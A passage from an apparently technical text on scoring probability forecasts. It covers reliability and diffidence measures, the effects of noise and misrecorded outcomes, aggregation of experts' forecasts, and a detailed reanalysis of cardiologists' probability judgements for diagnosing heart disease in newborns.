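If an expert is perfectly reliable, each forecast has an expected R of zero, so the expected mean R is also zero, however many forecasts the record contains. By contrast, Murphy's reliability (REL) squares the gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so chance gaps in either direction increase it.

In a group of n forecasts at p, a reliable expert's squared gap averages p(1 − p)/n. The group makes up n/N of the record, so it adds p(1 − p)/N to REL on average, however many forecasts it contains. Suppose an analyst spreads 100 forecasts over ten bins centred on 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The ten values of p(1 − p) add up to 1.675, so a perfectly reliable expert has an average REL of about 0.017. The over-confident expert in the example has a lower REL, 0.008, but used only three different probabilities, for which chance alone would produce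 about 0.004.

Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, found that the usual formulas overestimate REL and underestimate the uncertainty term, while resolution can err either way. They showed that no unbiased version of the split exists, but proposed one with smaller biases. It subtracts from REL the amount

(1/N) Σ nₖfₖ(1 − fₖ)/(nₖ − 1),

where nₖ is the number of forecasts in group k and fₖ is the fraction of those events that happened. For the 100 forecasts this is 0.0058, and it cuts REL from 0.008 to 0.0022.

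The correction changes how much improvement the expert should expect from relabelling the groups. REL is supposed to measure that improvement, but the analyst chose the new labels by looking at the outcomes. According to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011), the uncorrected split overstates how well recalibrated forecasts would score. In the example, the labels 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 fit the old record well but may be slightly wrong for the next 100 events, so relabelling would probably improve the score by nearer 0.002 than 0.008.

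Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, compared the usual and corrected estimates of REL on 100 simulated records of 250 forecasts, for which the true REL was 0.034. The usual estimate was too high by 0.0032 on average, and the corrected one was too low by 0.0012. The bias can matter even in a long record if the forecasts are good. Siegert also used a simple statistical model to forecast, for every day of the 1990s, whether the next day in Dresden would be more than 5°C warmer than normal for the season. REL was 0.0009 before the correction and 0.0004 after it. The corrected estimate can fall below zero, which is impossible for the true REL.

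### Forecasts that depend on the same event

The formula for Z adds up the variances of the individual forecasts, which is correct only if their errors are unrelated. If an expert gives a probability of 0.9 to each of ten events that all depend on one election, so that either all ten happen or none do, the ten forecasts amount to one. For a perfectly reliable expert, the sum of R is then −0.8 nine times in ten and 7.2 one time in ten. The standard deviation of this sum is 2.4, but the formula gives 0.76, so the analyst calculates a Z of 9.5 when none of the events happen.

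Shared events leave the expected value of mean R at zero and change only its margin of error. If the forecasts come in groups of m, and the values of R within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the sum is larger than the formula says by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If the 100 forecasts had come in twenty groups of five with a correlation of 0.3, the factor would be 2.2, and Z would fall from 2.9 to about 2.0. An analyst who doesn't know the correlation can add up R within each group and work out the margin of error from how much the group totals vary.

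Related events cause no trouble if the expert learns each outcome before making the next forecast, because a reliable expert takes the earlier outcomes into account. Spiegelhalter and colleagues cite a proof that Z is still approximately normal for long series of such forecasts.

The problem returns when a single judgement covers many cases. The expert who supplied the probabilities for the blue-baby program said that 20% of those with asphyxia would have persistent foetal circulation, one of the six diseases. Of the 31 such babies in the records, 19 had it, whereas the expert's figure implied about six. A chi-squared test on all six diseases gives 54.1, far beyond what chance would produce. But the expert had also given a range of 5% to 30%, and Spiegelhalter and colleagues gave this judgement the weight of only about four past cases. If the 20% was wrong, it was wrong for all 31 babies.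 Allowing for this reduces the statistic to 8.1, which chance would exceed 17% of the time. The formula above gives the same reduction, a factor of 6.7, for a group of 31 with a correlation of 0.19.

### Forecasts of replication studies

Z makes it possible to compare groups of forecasts of different sizes. *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* (Pawel and Held, 2020) applied it to forecasts for four projects in which researchers repeated published experiments. Each forecast was the probability that the repeat experiment would find a statistically significant effect. A naive model used the original result without adjustment. An adjusted model shrank the original effect towards zero, especially if the evidence for it was weak, and allowed the true effect to differ somewhat between the two studies. In two of the projects, researchers had also traded on the outcomes in a prediction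 market, where prices serve as probabilities.

| Field | Repeats | Significant | Expected by naive model | Z, naive model | Z, adjusted model | Z, market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 18 | 11 | 15.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Philosophy | 31 | 23 | 27.8 | 3.3 | 0.2 | none held |
| Psychology | 73 | 24 | 55.4 | 10.0 | 5.2 | none held |
| Social sciences | 21 | 13 | 19.9 | 7.2 | 3.4 | −2.0 |

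The naive model was over-confident in every field. The adjustments were enough to correct this in economics and philosophy, but in the other two fields the published effects shrank more when the studies were repeated than the adjusted model allowed for.

The negative value comes from the social-science market, where prices implied 13.3 successful replications and 13 occurred. Every study that replicated had a higher price than every study that did not, so the traders could have set more extreme prices. With only 21 studies, the evidence for diffidence is weak, as Pawel and Held say. They could not calculate a log-odds calibration slope for this market because the best-fitting slope is infinite when forecasts separate the outcomes perfectly.

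Z measures the strength of the evidence for a fault, not the size of the fault. The naive model had a higher Z in psychology than in the social sciences, but its mean R was probably lower. In psychology the standard error of mean R was at most 0.25/√73, or 0.029, so a Z of 10.0 means that mean R was at most about 0.29. In the social sciences the average forecast was 0.95, so mean D was at most 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. Subtracting this from the Brier score of 0.346 leaves a mean R of at least about 0.30.

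### A positive Z does not mean that predictions are too high

When forecasts are below one half, the meaning of Z's sign reverses, as it does for mean R, so a positive Z means that the predictions are too low. Medical researchers sometimes misread the sign. MacCarthy and Pazoki (2024), in *Using Machine Learning to Evaluate the Value of Genetic Liabilities*, state that a positive Z means the predicted probability of the disease is too high and a negative Z that it is too low, which is true only of forecasts above one half.

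Koziol shows this with simulations of 1,000 forecasts in which every event was five percentage points more likely than stated. Z was positive when all the forecasts were below 0.45 and negative when they were all above 0.5. The formula implies average Z values of about 4.5 and −3.8, respectively. If the forecasts are spread evenly around one half, the two effects cancel and Z does not reveal the fault. The calzone guide likewise lists changes in disease prevalence among the faults that the test detects poorly.

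MacCarthy and Pazoki's own results fit the correct reading, that a negative Z indicates diffidence. They trained models to identify people with high blood pressure and tested the models on 73,414 people. A neural network had a Z of −14.4 and a calibration slope of 1.18, and a random forest that also used genetic information had a Z of −5.6 and a slope of 1.06. Slopes above 1 mean that the predictions varied too little, which is diffidence. About 48% of the people in the study had high blood pressure, so predictions that were uniformly too high or too low would have had little effect on Z.

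The network's fault was also smaller than you might infer from a Z of −14.4. With so many people, the standard error of mean R was less than 0.001, so mean R was between −0.014 and zero.

### Noise in the stated probabilities

Z can rule out chance in the outcomes, but a significant value does not show that the expert's beliefs were at fault. People asked the same question twice often give different answers. Suppose an expert believes q but states p = q + u, where u is a random slip that averages zero, has a variance of s² and is unrelated to the belief or the outcome. Then

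R = (2q + 2u − 1)(q + u − e) = (2q − 1)(q − e) + u(2q − 1) + 2u(q − e) + 2u².

The first term is the R the expert would have had without the slip. The next two terms average zero and the last averages 2s², so noise adds 2s² to mean R. Half of this increase comes from a worse Brier score. The other half comes from a lower D, because the scattered forecasts look more certain, on average, than the beliefs behind them.

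Noise with a standard deviation of s adds 2s² to mean R, so a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 0.02. To account for all of the 0.064 in the example, the standard deviation would have to be 0.18. An analyst can estimate the noise by asking some of the questions again later. If the errors in the two answers are independent, the average squared difference between the answers is also 2s², which is the amount to subtract from mean R. If noise caused the whole 0.064, the expert would typically change an answer by about 0.25, for example from 0.9 to 0.65. This method will underestimate the noise if the expert remembers the first answers.

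Rounding to the nearest tenth has little effect on the mean R over most of the scale. The beliefs behind a stated 0.7 lie between 0.65 and 0.75, and if they are spread evenly they average 0.7. At the ends of the scale, however, the beliefs lie on only one side of the stated value. Beliefs spread evenly between 0.95 and 1 average 0.975, so stating 1 for all of them gives a mean R of 0.025.

Larger slips near the ends of the probability scale can have the opposite effect, since a stated probability near 1 can err much further downward than upward. Suppose an expert's belief of 0.95 is reliable, but the expert says 1 half the time and 0.7 the other half. Mean R is 0.05 when the expert says 1 and −0.10 when the expert says 0.7, so overall the expert looks diffident.

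### Wrongly recorded outcomes

Errors in the outcomes also make reliable experts look over-confident. If a fraction m of the outcomes go into the records the wrong way round, events with a probability of p appear to happen with a frequency of

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)m = p − m(2p − 1).

If a proportion m of outcomes is misrecorded, events given a probability p seem to happen at a rate closer to one half than p is, and a reliable expert has a mean R of m(2p − 1)². With 5% of outcomes misrecorded, events that an expert correctly gives a probability of 0.95 seem to happen only 90.5% of the time, and mean R is 0.05 × 0.81 = 0.04. After 100 such forecasts Z averages about 2.1, and the expert would fail the test nearly half the time because of the recording errors.

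Over a whole record, misrecording adds m(1 − 4 × mean D) to a reliable expert's mean R. This penalty is largest for experts who are rightly confident, and zero for those who always say 0.5.

The two kinds of recording error need not be equally common. In the blue-baby program, the expert estimated that reports would wrongly include one heart-tracing abnormality for 5% of the babies without it and miss it for 10% of those with it. If 90% of babies with some disease have an abnormality with these error rates, it will appear in only 81.5% of their reports, and an expert who says 0.9 will have a mean R of 0.068. The hospital took these reports by telephone, so errors were a concern. Spiegelhalter and colleagues gave the abnormality and the report of it separate probabilities, so they could score the program on its probabilities for what would be reported.

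### Over-confidence and under-confidence in the same data

For years two groups of psychologists disagreed about whether people are over-confident or under-confident. One group gave people problems with a known correct probability and averaged the answers to each problem. The averages were too close to one half, which suggested under-confidence. The other group sorted answers by stated probability and counted how often the statements were true, as in a calibration curve, and found over-confidence. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same data by changing the method of analysis. They then reproduced both results with a model in which people report their underlying judgements with random error.

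Suppose half of a set of events have a probability of 0.9 and the other half have 0.1. Someone knows which is which but writes down the wrong number one time in ten. The average answer for the 0.9 events is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which looks too cautious. Among the events given an answer of 0.9, nine tenths have that probability and one tenth have a probability of 0.1, so 82% of them happen and the answer looks too bold. R sorts events by stated probability, so it shows the over-confidence. The mean of R is 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064, the same as for the expert with 100 forecasts, although this person's beliefs are perfect.

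Not everyone accepted random error as an explanation of over-confidence. Harvey (1997) replied that people who call over-confidence a product of random error seem to mean something quite different by the word from what psychologists had set out to explain. Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, also answered the methodological and psychological doubts about the earlier findings. Ariely and colleagues, who included two of the three researchers who proposed the error model, wrote that random error may not cause over-confidence but at the very least makes it look larger.

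Whether a non-zero score comes from mistaken beliefs or from noise matters more to psychologists than to people who rely on forecasts. A doctor who acts on a stated 0.9 when the event happens 82% of the time will be wrong equally often whether the cause is vanity or carelessness in writing down the number. But the remedies differ, because averaging several answers from the same person reduces noise but does not correct a mistaken belief.

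The choice of questions can also make people look over-confident. Suppose someone answers 100 general-knowledge questions, says 0.9 every time, and gets ten wrong, all of them trick questions. That person is well calibrated. If an examiner adds ten more trick questions and the person gets those wrong too, 90 answers out of 110 are right, or 82%, and mean R rises from zero to about 0.065. Ariely and colleagues describe this as a rival explanation of the psychologists' findings. Several such artefacts may contribute to the hard–easy effect, in which people look over-confident on hard questions and diffident on easy ones. Harvey thought that some over-confidence remains even with representative questions.

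### Why averages of several experts look diffident

Averaging forecasts reverses the effect of noise. For any event, the average of several experts' Brier scores equals the Brier score of their average forecast plus the variance of the forecasts. The average of their Ds equals the D of the average forecast minus the same variance. Subtracting one from the other gives

R of the average forecast = average R of the experts − 2 × variance between the experts.

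If the experts all hold the same belief and differ only through random slips, averaging their forecasts gradually removes the 2s² that the slips added, and mean R approaches its noise-free value. If they disagree because they know different things, there may be no noise to remove, and the average of reliable experts is diffident. For example, the two doctors with independent evidence, who each say 0.8 or 0.2, disagree about 32% of their patients, and the variance between their forecasts for those patients is 0.09. Each doctor has a mean R of zero, but their averaged forecast has a mean R over all patients of −2 × 0.32 × 0.09, or about −0.058.

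Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why combined forecasts tend to be too close to one half. First, if the best available probability is 0.99, errors can lower an individual forecast a long way but hardly raise it, so the average comes out too low. The median avoids this problem because errors in either direction are equally common. Second, forecasters who know that they lack some of the evidence sensibly stay closer to one half. The group as a whole has more of the evidence than any member, so both the average and the median of their forecasts are too cautious.

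They tested this on a forecasting tournament in which 1,973 people gave probabilities for international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. To make the group's forecasts more extreme they used the formula

new p = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ],

which multiplies the log-odds by a. They looked for the a that gave the best Brier score on the 80 questions with two possible answers, splitting the forecasters on each question by how expert they considered themselves.

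| Forecasters | Combined by | Best a | Reduction in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 21% |
| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 9% |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 29% |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 17% |

An a of 2.43 turns an average forecast of 0.7 into 0.89. Both explanations fit the table, since the median needs less adjustment than the mean, and forecasts from the more expert forecasters, who presumably felt they were missing less information, need less than those from the others. The reductions are somewhat overstated because Baron and colleagues chose each a using the same outcomes they scored.

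Each member may be well calibrated, so asking them to be bolder would be a mistake. An organisation that wants the group's opinion has to make the adjustment afterwards.

Sometimes an average forecast needs the opposite adjustment. Baron and colleagues later found cases in which the best a was below 1, presumably because the individual forecasts were much too extreme. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) also examines when an average forecast should be made less extreme. The formula for R gives a simple check. If the experts' own mean R is 0.064 and the standard deviation between them is 0.1, averaging lowers mean R by only 0.02, so the group's forecast is still over-confident.

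## The heart disease study and the scoring of groups

The three cardiologists made nearly a thousand judgements, including the one about aortic stenosis in the earlier examples. Spiegelhalter and colleagues compared these judgements with the records of 200 babies. They then averaged D and R by disease and by question to see which judgements the doctors should reconsider.

### The judgements and the babies

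Great Ormond Street Hospital in London receives about 200 newborns a year with suspected congenital heart disease. Treatment has to start before the baby travels, so a hospital doctor must make a provisional diagnosis from what the referring paediatrician reports over the telephone. *Evaluation of a Diagnostic Algorithm for Heart Disease in Neonates* (Franklin, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 1991) reports how often these diagnoses were right. After an ordinary conversation, the specialists chose the right one of 27 disease categories for 54% of 71 babies. When the conversation followed a standard questionnaire, they were right for 64% of 203 babies. An algorithm using fixed rules would have been right for 78%.

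Fixed rules work badly when answers are missing or inconsistent, so the researchers also wanted a program that could reason with probabilities. The 1989 study tested whether doctors could supply those probabilities. It covered 27 diseases and 24 questions for the referring paediatrician, such as what the baby's main problem was and whether the baby was grunting. For each disease, the cardiologists agreed on a range for the percentage of affected newborns who would show each possible finding. For example, they thought 30–40% of babies with hypoplastic left heart (an underdeveloped left side of the heart) would grunt.

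The 24 questions had 61 possible answers in total. Since the percentages for each question had to add up to 100%, only 37 of the 61 percentages were independent for each disease, which makes 999 judgements in all.

To score the judgements, the researchers replaced each range with its midpoint. If the midpoints for a question did not add up to 100%, the researchers rescaled them to total 100%. For the main problem in aortic stenosis, the midpoints were 92.5% for heart failure and 4.5% for a murmur without other symptoms, which became 0.954 and 0.046. A single number is enough for scoring one case, because experts who are unsure of a probability minimise their expected Brier score by stating the average of the values they consider possible.

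A standard form recorded what the paediatricians reported by telephone about each of the 200 babies, and an ultrasound scan or a catheter test at the hospital later established the disease. The 24 questions for each baby could have produced 4,800 answers, but some were missing, which left 3,944 to score. The mean Brier score was 0.12, and the means for individual diseases ranged from 0.08 to 0.22.

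Taken together, the probabilities matched events well. For instance, of 297 findings that the cardiologists had given a probability between 41% and 50%, 131 (44%) occurred. Spiegelhalter and colleagues called the reliability "striking", although they found that the judgements tended to be too extreme.

### Reading D and R together

The researchers plotted each disease as a point, with its mean D on one axis and its mean R on the other, to distinguish misjudged diseases from those that simply vary from baby to baby. They made a second plot for the questions. Each of the four corners of a plot has a different interpretation, and the study had examples of all four.

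| | Mean R near zero | Mean R well above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Low mean D | Findings are consistent, and the doctors know what they are. Example: the question about heart rate | The doctors think findings are consistent, but they are not. Example: non-urgent heart disease |
| High mean D | Findings vary, and the doctors know how often each occurs. Examples: persistent foetal circulation, and the question about heart failure | Findings vary, and the doctors misjudge how often each occurs. Example: the question about the lungs on a chest X-ray |

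The top right corner is the most worrying for a diagnostic program, because the program would treat a finding as near-conclusive when it is not. The bottom left corner needs no correction, even though its Brier scores are poor. Persistent foetal circulation, in which a newborn's blood keeps bypassing the lungs as it did before birth, presents in many ways, and the cardiologists' probabilities reflected that.

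A point in the bottom right corner deserves more attention than its R suggests, because a high D leaves little room for a high R. Suppose a finding never occurs. If doctors gave it a probability of 0.7, D is 0.21 and R is 0.28, but if they called it certain, D is zero and R is 1. Both judgements are completely wrong about the finding, but the second lies much further from zero on the plot.

### Six combinations of disease and question

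The study's published tables give the ranges and outcomes for three diseases and two questions, but not the scores for these six combinations. The scores below are new calculations from those tables.

| Question | Disease | Stated probabilities | Telephone reports | Mean D | Mean R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main problem? | Non-urgent heart disease | Murmur 100% | Murmur in 11 of 21 | 0.00 | +0.48 |
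| Main problem? | Aortic stenosis | Heart failure 95%, murmur 5% | Heart failure in 2 of 4, murmur in 1, cyanosis in 1 | 0.04 | +0.42 |
| Main problem? | Hypoplastic left heart | Heart failure 91%, cyanosis 7%, murmur 1% | Heart failure in 18 of 20, cyanosis in 2 | 0.08 | +0.01 |
| Grunting? | Non-urgent heart disease | 7.5% | 0 of 21 | 0.07 | −0.06 |
| Grunting? | Aortic stenosis | 10% | 0 of 4 | 0.09 | −0.08 |
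| Grunting? | Hypoplastic left heart | 35% | 7 of 19 | 0.23 | +0.01 |

In the first row, the cardiologists were certain that a baby with non-urgent disease would have a murmur and no other symptoms. R is therefore 0 for each of the 11 babies who had only a murmur and 1 for each of the other 10, and the mean is 10/21. In the second row, R is −0.04 for each of the two babies with heart failure, 0.87 for the baby with the murmur and 0.91 for the baby with cyanosis, a blue tinge caused by lack of oxygen. These add up to about 1.7, or 0.42 per baby.

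The judgements about hypoplastic left heart were excellent on both questions. The two grunting scores below zero suggest diffidence, since the cardiologists allowed for a few grunting babies and there were none. But this evidence is weak, because even if the stated 7.5% and 10% were exactly right, there would be about a 13% chance that neither sample, of 21 and 4 babies, included a grunting baby.

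An analyst can pool the six combinations by question or by disease.

| Group | Answers | Mean D | Mean R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main problem? | 45 | 0.04 | +0.26 |
| Grunting? | 44 | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| Non-urgent heart disease | 42 | 0.03 | +0.21 |
| Aortic stenosis | 8 | 0.07 | +0.17 |
| Hypoplastic left heart | 39 | 0.15 | +0.01 |

Pooling the scores by question shows over-confidence about the main problem and slight diffidence about grunting. Pooling them by disease gives three positive means, which hide the diffidence. A reader who saw only the disease scores might advise the cardiologists to be less sure of everything about non-urgent disease, although their only serious mistake was about its main problem.

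Pooling by question can mislead too. Non-urgent disease contributes 10 of the total R of 11.9 for the main problem, and without those babies the mean would fall from 0.26 to 0.08. Scoring each combination of disease and question would avoid this, but 27 diseases and 24 questions make 648 combinations, with an average of six answers each. Plotting the diseases and the questions separately is a reasonable compromise, as long as someone then breaks down any group with a high score.

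### Findings judged impossible

The cardiologists often gave a range of 0–0%, which ruled a finding out. Of 3,210 findings with a stated probability of zero, 74 (2.3%) occurred. Even if the cardiologists meant "less than 1%" when they wrote 0%, no more than about 32 should have occurred.

These mistakes add a lot to the total penalty. Each question has only one true answer, so the 74 findings belong to 74 of the 3,944 scored answers, or fewer than 2%. With at most five options, an answer that gives the true option a probability of zero has a Brier score between 0.625 and 1. The 74 answers therefore account for roughly 10% to 16% of the total penalty.

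Spiegelhalter and colleagues proposed treating every 0% as a range of 0–4%, with a midpoint close to the observed rate of 2.3%. For the main problem in non-urgent disease, this would, after rescaling, lower the probability of a murmur from 1 to 0.93 and raise the probabilities of the other four answers from 0 to about 0.02 each. Mean R would fall from 0.48 to 0.36, and the Brier score from 0.48 to 0.44. Probabilities equal to the observed frequencies would have scored 0.32.

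The remedy does so little here because the mistakes were unevenly spread. Eleven of the 74 come from two of the 648 combinations, the main problem in non-urgent disease and in aortic stenosis. A general allowance of 2% prevents infinite logarithmic penalties, but it is far too small for judgements as wrong as these and too large for findings that are impossible. The researchers also chose the allowance after seeing the outcomes, so only new cases could show whether 2% is the right figure.

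### Telephone reports and referrals

The cardiologists were thinking of what a specialist would find on examining the baby, but the data came from what a paediatrician said on the telephone. Mistaken reports, like other recording errors, make sound judgements look over-confident. Spiegelhalter and colleagues thought this might explain the extreme probabilities and planned to compare them with findings at the specialist hospital.

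Misreporting alone is an unlikely explanation for the result for non-urgent disease, since the paediatricians would have had to name the wrong main problem for 10 of 21 babies. Their reports of grunting agreed well with the cardiologists' expectations. However, deciding which problem is the main one takes more judgement than noticing whether a baby grunts, so reports of the main problem may be more prone to error.

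Referral could also have distorted the comparison. The cardiologists were estimating how newborns with each disease present, but the 200 babies were those whose doctors had telephoned a specialist hospital. Suppose 90% of babies with non-urgent disease have only a murmur, and paediatricians refer one in nine of these but all of the others. Half of the referred babies will then have some other main problem. A judgement of 90% would be accurate for all babies with the disease but far too high for those referred, and the stated 100% would be too high for both groups. Spiegelhalter and colleagues wrote in their 1993 paper on the program for blue babies that the way paediatricians select cases for referral deserved deeper analysis, and suggested including it in the model.

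An earlier study of acute abdominal pain, by Leaper and colleagues in 1972, had criticised the use of doctors' probabilities in diagnosis. Spiegelhalter and colleagues pointed out that it compared only the final diagnoses and did not identify which kinds of probability the doctors got wrong. They also thought that heart disease in babies might be easier to judge, because specialists had studied its presentation more carefully.

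### Judgements as imaginary cases

The width of each range did not affect the scores, but the researchers used it to decide how quickly a program should learn from new cases. They treated each judgement as if it summarised imaginary past patients, with a narrower range representing more patients.

For hypoplastic left heart, the range for grunting was 30–40%. The researchers assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that the odds were about 2 to 1 that the true percentage lay inside the range, as they would be for a range of one standard error on either side of an estimate. A sample of n patients gives a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). If h is half the width of the range, setting the standard error equal to h gives

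n = p(1 − p)/h² = 0.35 × 0.65/0.05² = 91.

The judgement is therefore equivalent to 91 imaginary babies, of whom 32 grunted. If the next baby with the disease grunts, the fraction becomes 33 out of 92. After the 19 real babies, 7 of whom grunted, the fraction had risen only from 32/91, or 0.352, to 39/110, or 0.355, because the original judgement was so accurate.

When a question has several answers, each can have a different n, and the researchers used the smallest. For the question about the main problem in aortic stenosis, the cardiologists' range of 90–95% for heart failure is equivalent to 111 babies, and their range of 2–7% for a murmur is equivalent to 69. Using 69 gives 65.8 imaginary babies with heart failure and 3.2 with a murmur. Adding the four real babies brings the total to 73. The probability of heart failure falls to 0.929, that of a murmur rises to 0.058, and that of cyanosis,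 which the cardiologists had ruled out, rises from zero to 1/73, or 0.014.

If an expert gives only 0–0% and 100–100% for a question, the formula implies an infinite number of imaginary patients, and no number of real ones can change the result. This happened for the main problem in non-urgent disease. If each 0% becomes 0–4%, the formula gives 49 imaginary babies, so real cases can change the probabilities. After the 21 real cases, the probability of a murmur would fall from 0.93 to 0.81, still well above the 52% observed, because a narrow range around a wrong answer takes many cases to correct.

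Strictly, an analyst should score a learning program one baby at a time, using the probabilities it had reached before that baby arrived. The program's R then depends on the data as well as the expert's judgements. To judge the expert alone, the analyst has to use the original probabilities for every baby.

### The follow-up studies

The 1993 program for blue babies was a network of 20 linked variables that required 230 independent probabilities from an expert. The researchers tested it on 168 babies and calculated the logarithmic version of Z for ten items of information, such as the baby's age and the X-ray report. Each item had one value of Z for predictions made from the general frequencies alone and another for predictions that also used everything else known about the baby.

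| Probabilities used | Z below −2 | Z between −2 and 2 | Z above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's original figures | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Figures updated after each baby | 1 | 18 | 1 |

Of the 20 values for the original figures, 13 were negative. The two large positive values were for how many babies had suffered asphyxia at birth and how common each disease was. Most of the values for reported symptoms and test results were negative, a sign of diffidence. Updating removed nearly all of the large values, both positive and negative.

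With updating, the network ranked the correct disease first for 110 of the 168 babies. A much simpler program, which treated the findings as independent of one another once the disease was known, did so for 113, although its disease probabilities had a worse logarithmic score. Spiegelhalter and colleagues attributed the network's lower count mainly to its diffident probabilities, which weakened the evidence so much that rarer diseases could not rank first.

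Overly cautious probabilities can change which disease appears more likely. Suppose a finding occurs in 90% of babies with a rare disease and 5% of those with a common one. Observing it multiplies the odds on the rare disease by 18. An expert who cautiously says 80% and 10% multiplies them by only 8. If the common disease was ten times as likely to begin with, the correct figures make the rare disease more likely, at odds of 1.8 to 1, but the cautious figures still favour the common one, with odds of 0.8 to 1 on the rare disease.

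The 1989 judgements were too extreme and the 1993 ones not extreme enough, but the two studies tested different things. The 1993 network allowed for errors in the telephone reports, and such errors had made the cardiologists' scores worse in 1989. If the expert overestimated the error rates, the network's probabilities would look diffident even if the medical judgements were sound. The researchers had also adjusted 13 of the network's 114 probability distributions after trying it on typical cases.

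*Empirical-Evaluation of Prior Beliefs About Frequencies* (Spiegelhalter, 1994) re-examined the heart disease judgements with more formal methods, including a significance test of whether the data contradicted the expert, and a Bayes factor, which compares how well the expert's beliefs and a rival set of beliefs predicted the data. The study found the judgements "to be of generally high quality" and recommended that diagnostic programs monitor and adapt such judgements automatically.

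### Groups chosen before the outcomes

Under perfect reliability, the expected mean of R is zero in any group defined without using the outcomes. Dawid's calibration theorem has the same condition, because an analyst who chose only dry days would find a rain frequency of zero whatever the forecasts were.

Grouping the babies by disease satisfies this condition, even though the hospital established the disease after the telephone call. The cardiologists had judged how likely each finding was given the disease, so the disease was part of the question. Grouping the babies by a reported finding, such as grunting, would violate the condition.

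Suppose a perfectly reliable expert gives 100 events a probability of 0.9, and 90 of them happen. The mean R is zero. If an analyst looks only at the 90 that happened, each has an R of −0.08, and the expert seems diffident. Z is −3.2, which would normally rule out chance. The expert seems diffident only because the analyst left out the ten events that did not happen, which justified saying 0.9 instead of 1.

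For events that the expert thought unlikely, the same selection has the opposite effect on R. If a reliable expert gives 100 events a probability of 0.1 and an analyst keeps only the 10 that happen, each has an R of 0.72 and the expert seems extremely over-confident. For both likely and unlikely events, the stated probabilities look too low because every selected event happened. Selecting only the cases in which the expert's favoured outcome occurred always makes a reliable expert look diffident, unless every forecast was 0, 0.5 or 1.

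People commonly select cases in this way after disasters. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in 2012 after a trial over the failure to warn the public, and the supreme court acquitted the scientists three years later. The paper's simulation shows how such hindsight can favour a bad forecaster. One forecaster knew everything predictable about a quantity, and a second had the same knowledge but added 2.5 to every forecast. Over all 10,000 cases, the first had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the second 6.96. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, the first had an error of 2.12 and the second 1.61, so the second appeared better.

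*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes how checking forecasts only when the event happens rewards exaggeration. If a shop checks its forecasts only on days when it runs out of strawberries, the forecaster gains by overstating the risk, since nobody examines the false alarms. The Brier score does not remove this incentive, because an expert who forecasts a probability p and is scored only when the event happens receives a penalty of (1 − p)², which they can reduce to zero by always giving a probability of 1.

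Lerch and colleagues conclude that analysts can safely group cases by forecast but should avoid grouping them by outcome. To learn how well a panel forecasts disasters, an analyst can therefore score every case where the panel gave a disaster a probability above some level, or every question about disasters, including those where no disaster occurred.

### False alarms among many groups

A reader who looks for the worst of the 27 diseases on a plot may pick one that stands out only by chance. Even if every judgement were perfectly reliable, each disease would have about a 4.6% chance of a Z value more than two standard deviations from zero. Among 27 diseases, that would produce 1.2 false alarms on average, with a 72% chance of at least one if the diseases were independent. To reduce the chance of any false alarm to 5%, an analyst would have to ignore values of Z between about −3.1 and 3.1.

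In the 1993 study, the researchers made 21 checks of the expert's probabilities for particular circumstances. In three of them, a neutral starting point would have predicted better than the expert's opinion, with Z values of 2.44, 2.30 and 1.84. The largest value concerned babies with lung disease. The expert expected 70% of them to be reported as sick, but only 6 of 16 were. Since about one value in 21 should lie beyond ±2 by chance, this is a good reason to ask the expert again but not strong evidence of a mistake.

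Small groups produce the most striking points. The standard deviation of mean R for yes/no questions can be as high as 0.125 with four babies, but is at most 0.02 with 160. Counting answers instead of babies would hide how small some groups are. The average disease in the 1989 study had 146 scored answers, but they came from only seven or eight babies, and a very sick baby may have unexpected answers to many questions at once. The average question had 164 answers, each from a different baby, so one unusual patient had less effect on its score.

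Readers can make these allowances if the analyst chooses the groups in advance and reports all of them. An analyst who tries many groupings and reports only the most extreme score has also used the outcomes to choose the group.

### Scoring mixed topics

Mean D and mean R for a large group are the averages of the means for its parts, weighted by the number of forecasts in each. Murphy's terms do not combine this way, because resolution and uncertainty depend on the base rate of the group the analyst chooses. Suppose a forecaster knows only that it rains on 90% of days in one town and 10% in another, and gives those figures as the forecasts every day. Resolution is zero within each town, because the forecast never changes. If both towns have equally many forecasts, the pooled resolution is 0.16, although the forecaster can't tell one day from another in either town. Mean D is 0.09 and mean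 R is zero in each town and in the pooled record.

Merkle and Hartman faced a harder version of this problem in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. They compared four forecasting systems on 76 questions about subjects such as elections, disease and financial markets. About 70% of the questions had two possible answers, and the rest had three to five. The choice of first answer was arbitrary, but it changed Murphy's and Yates's terms.

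Merkle and Hartman's solution was to shuffle the answers to each question, calculate all the terms, and repeat this many times. The Brier score is the same after every shuffle, but the other terms vary, so the analyst reports their averages. To give every question the same number of answers, they added imaginary answers that have a probability of zero and never occur. For yes/no questions, the average base rate after shuffling is close to 0.5, because one answer to each question happens and the other does not. They call this base rate artificial, but it is the same for every forecaster who answers the same questions.

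On a scale from 0 to 2, the best system had an overall score of 0.320 and the worst had 0.353. The worst system had the highest resolution of the four, at 0.607, but also the poorest reliability, at 0.198. The best system had a resolution of 0.597 and a reliability of 0.149. This suggests that the worst system came last because it was poorly calibrated, not because it couldn't tell likely answers from unlikely ones. Fifty shuffles gave nearly the same results as 500, but rounding the forecasts to the nearest 0.05 instead of 0.1 changed both resolution and reliability by about 0.02.

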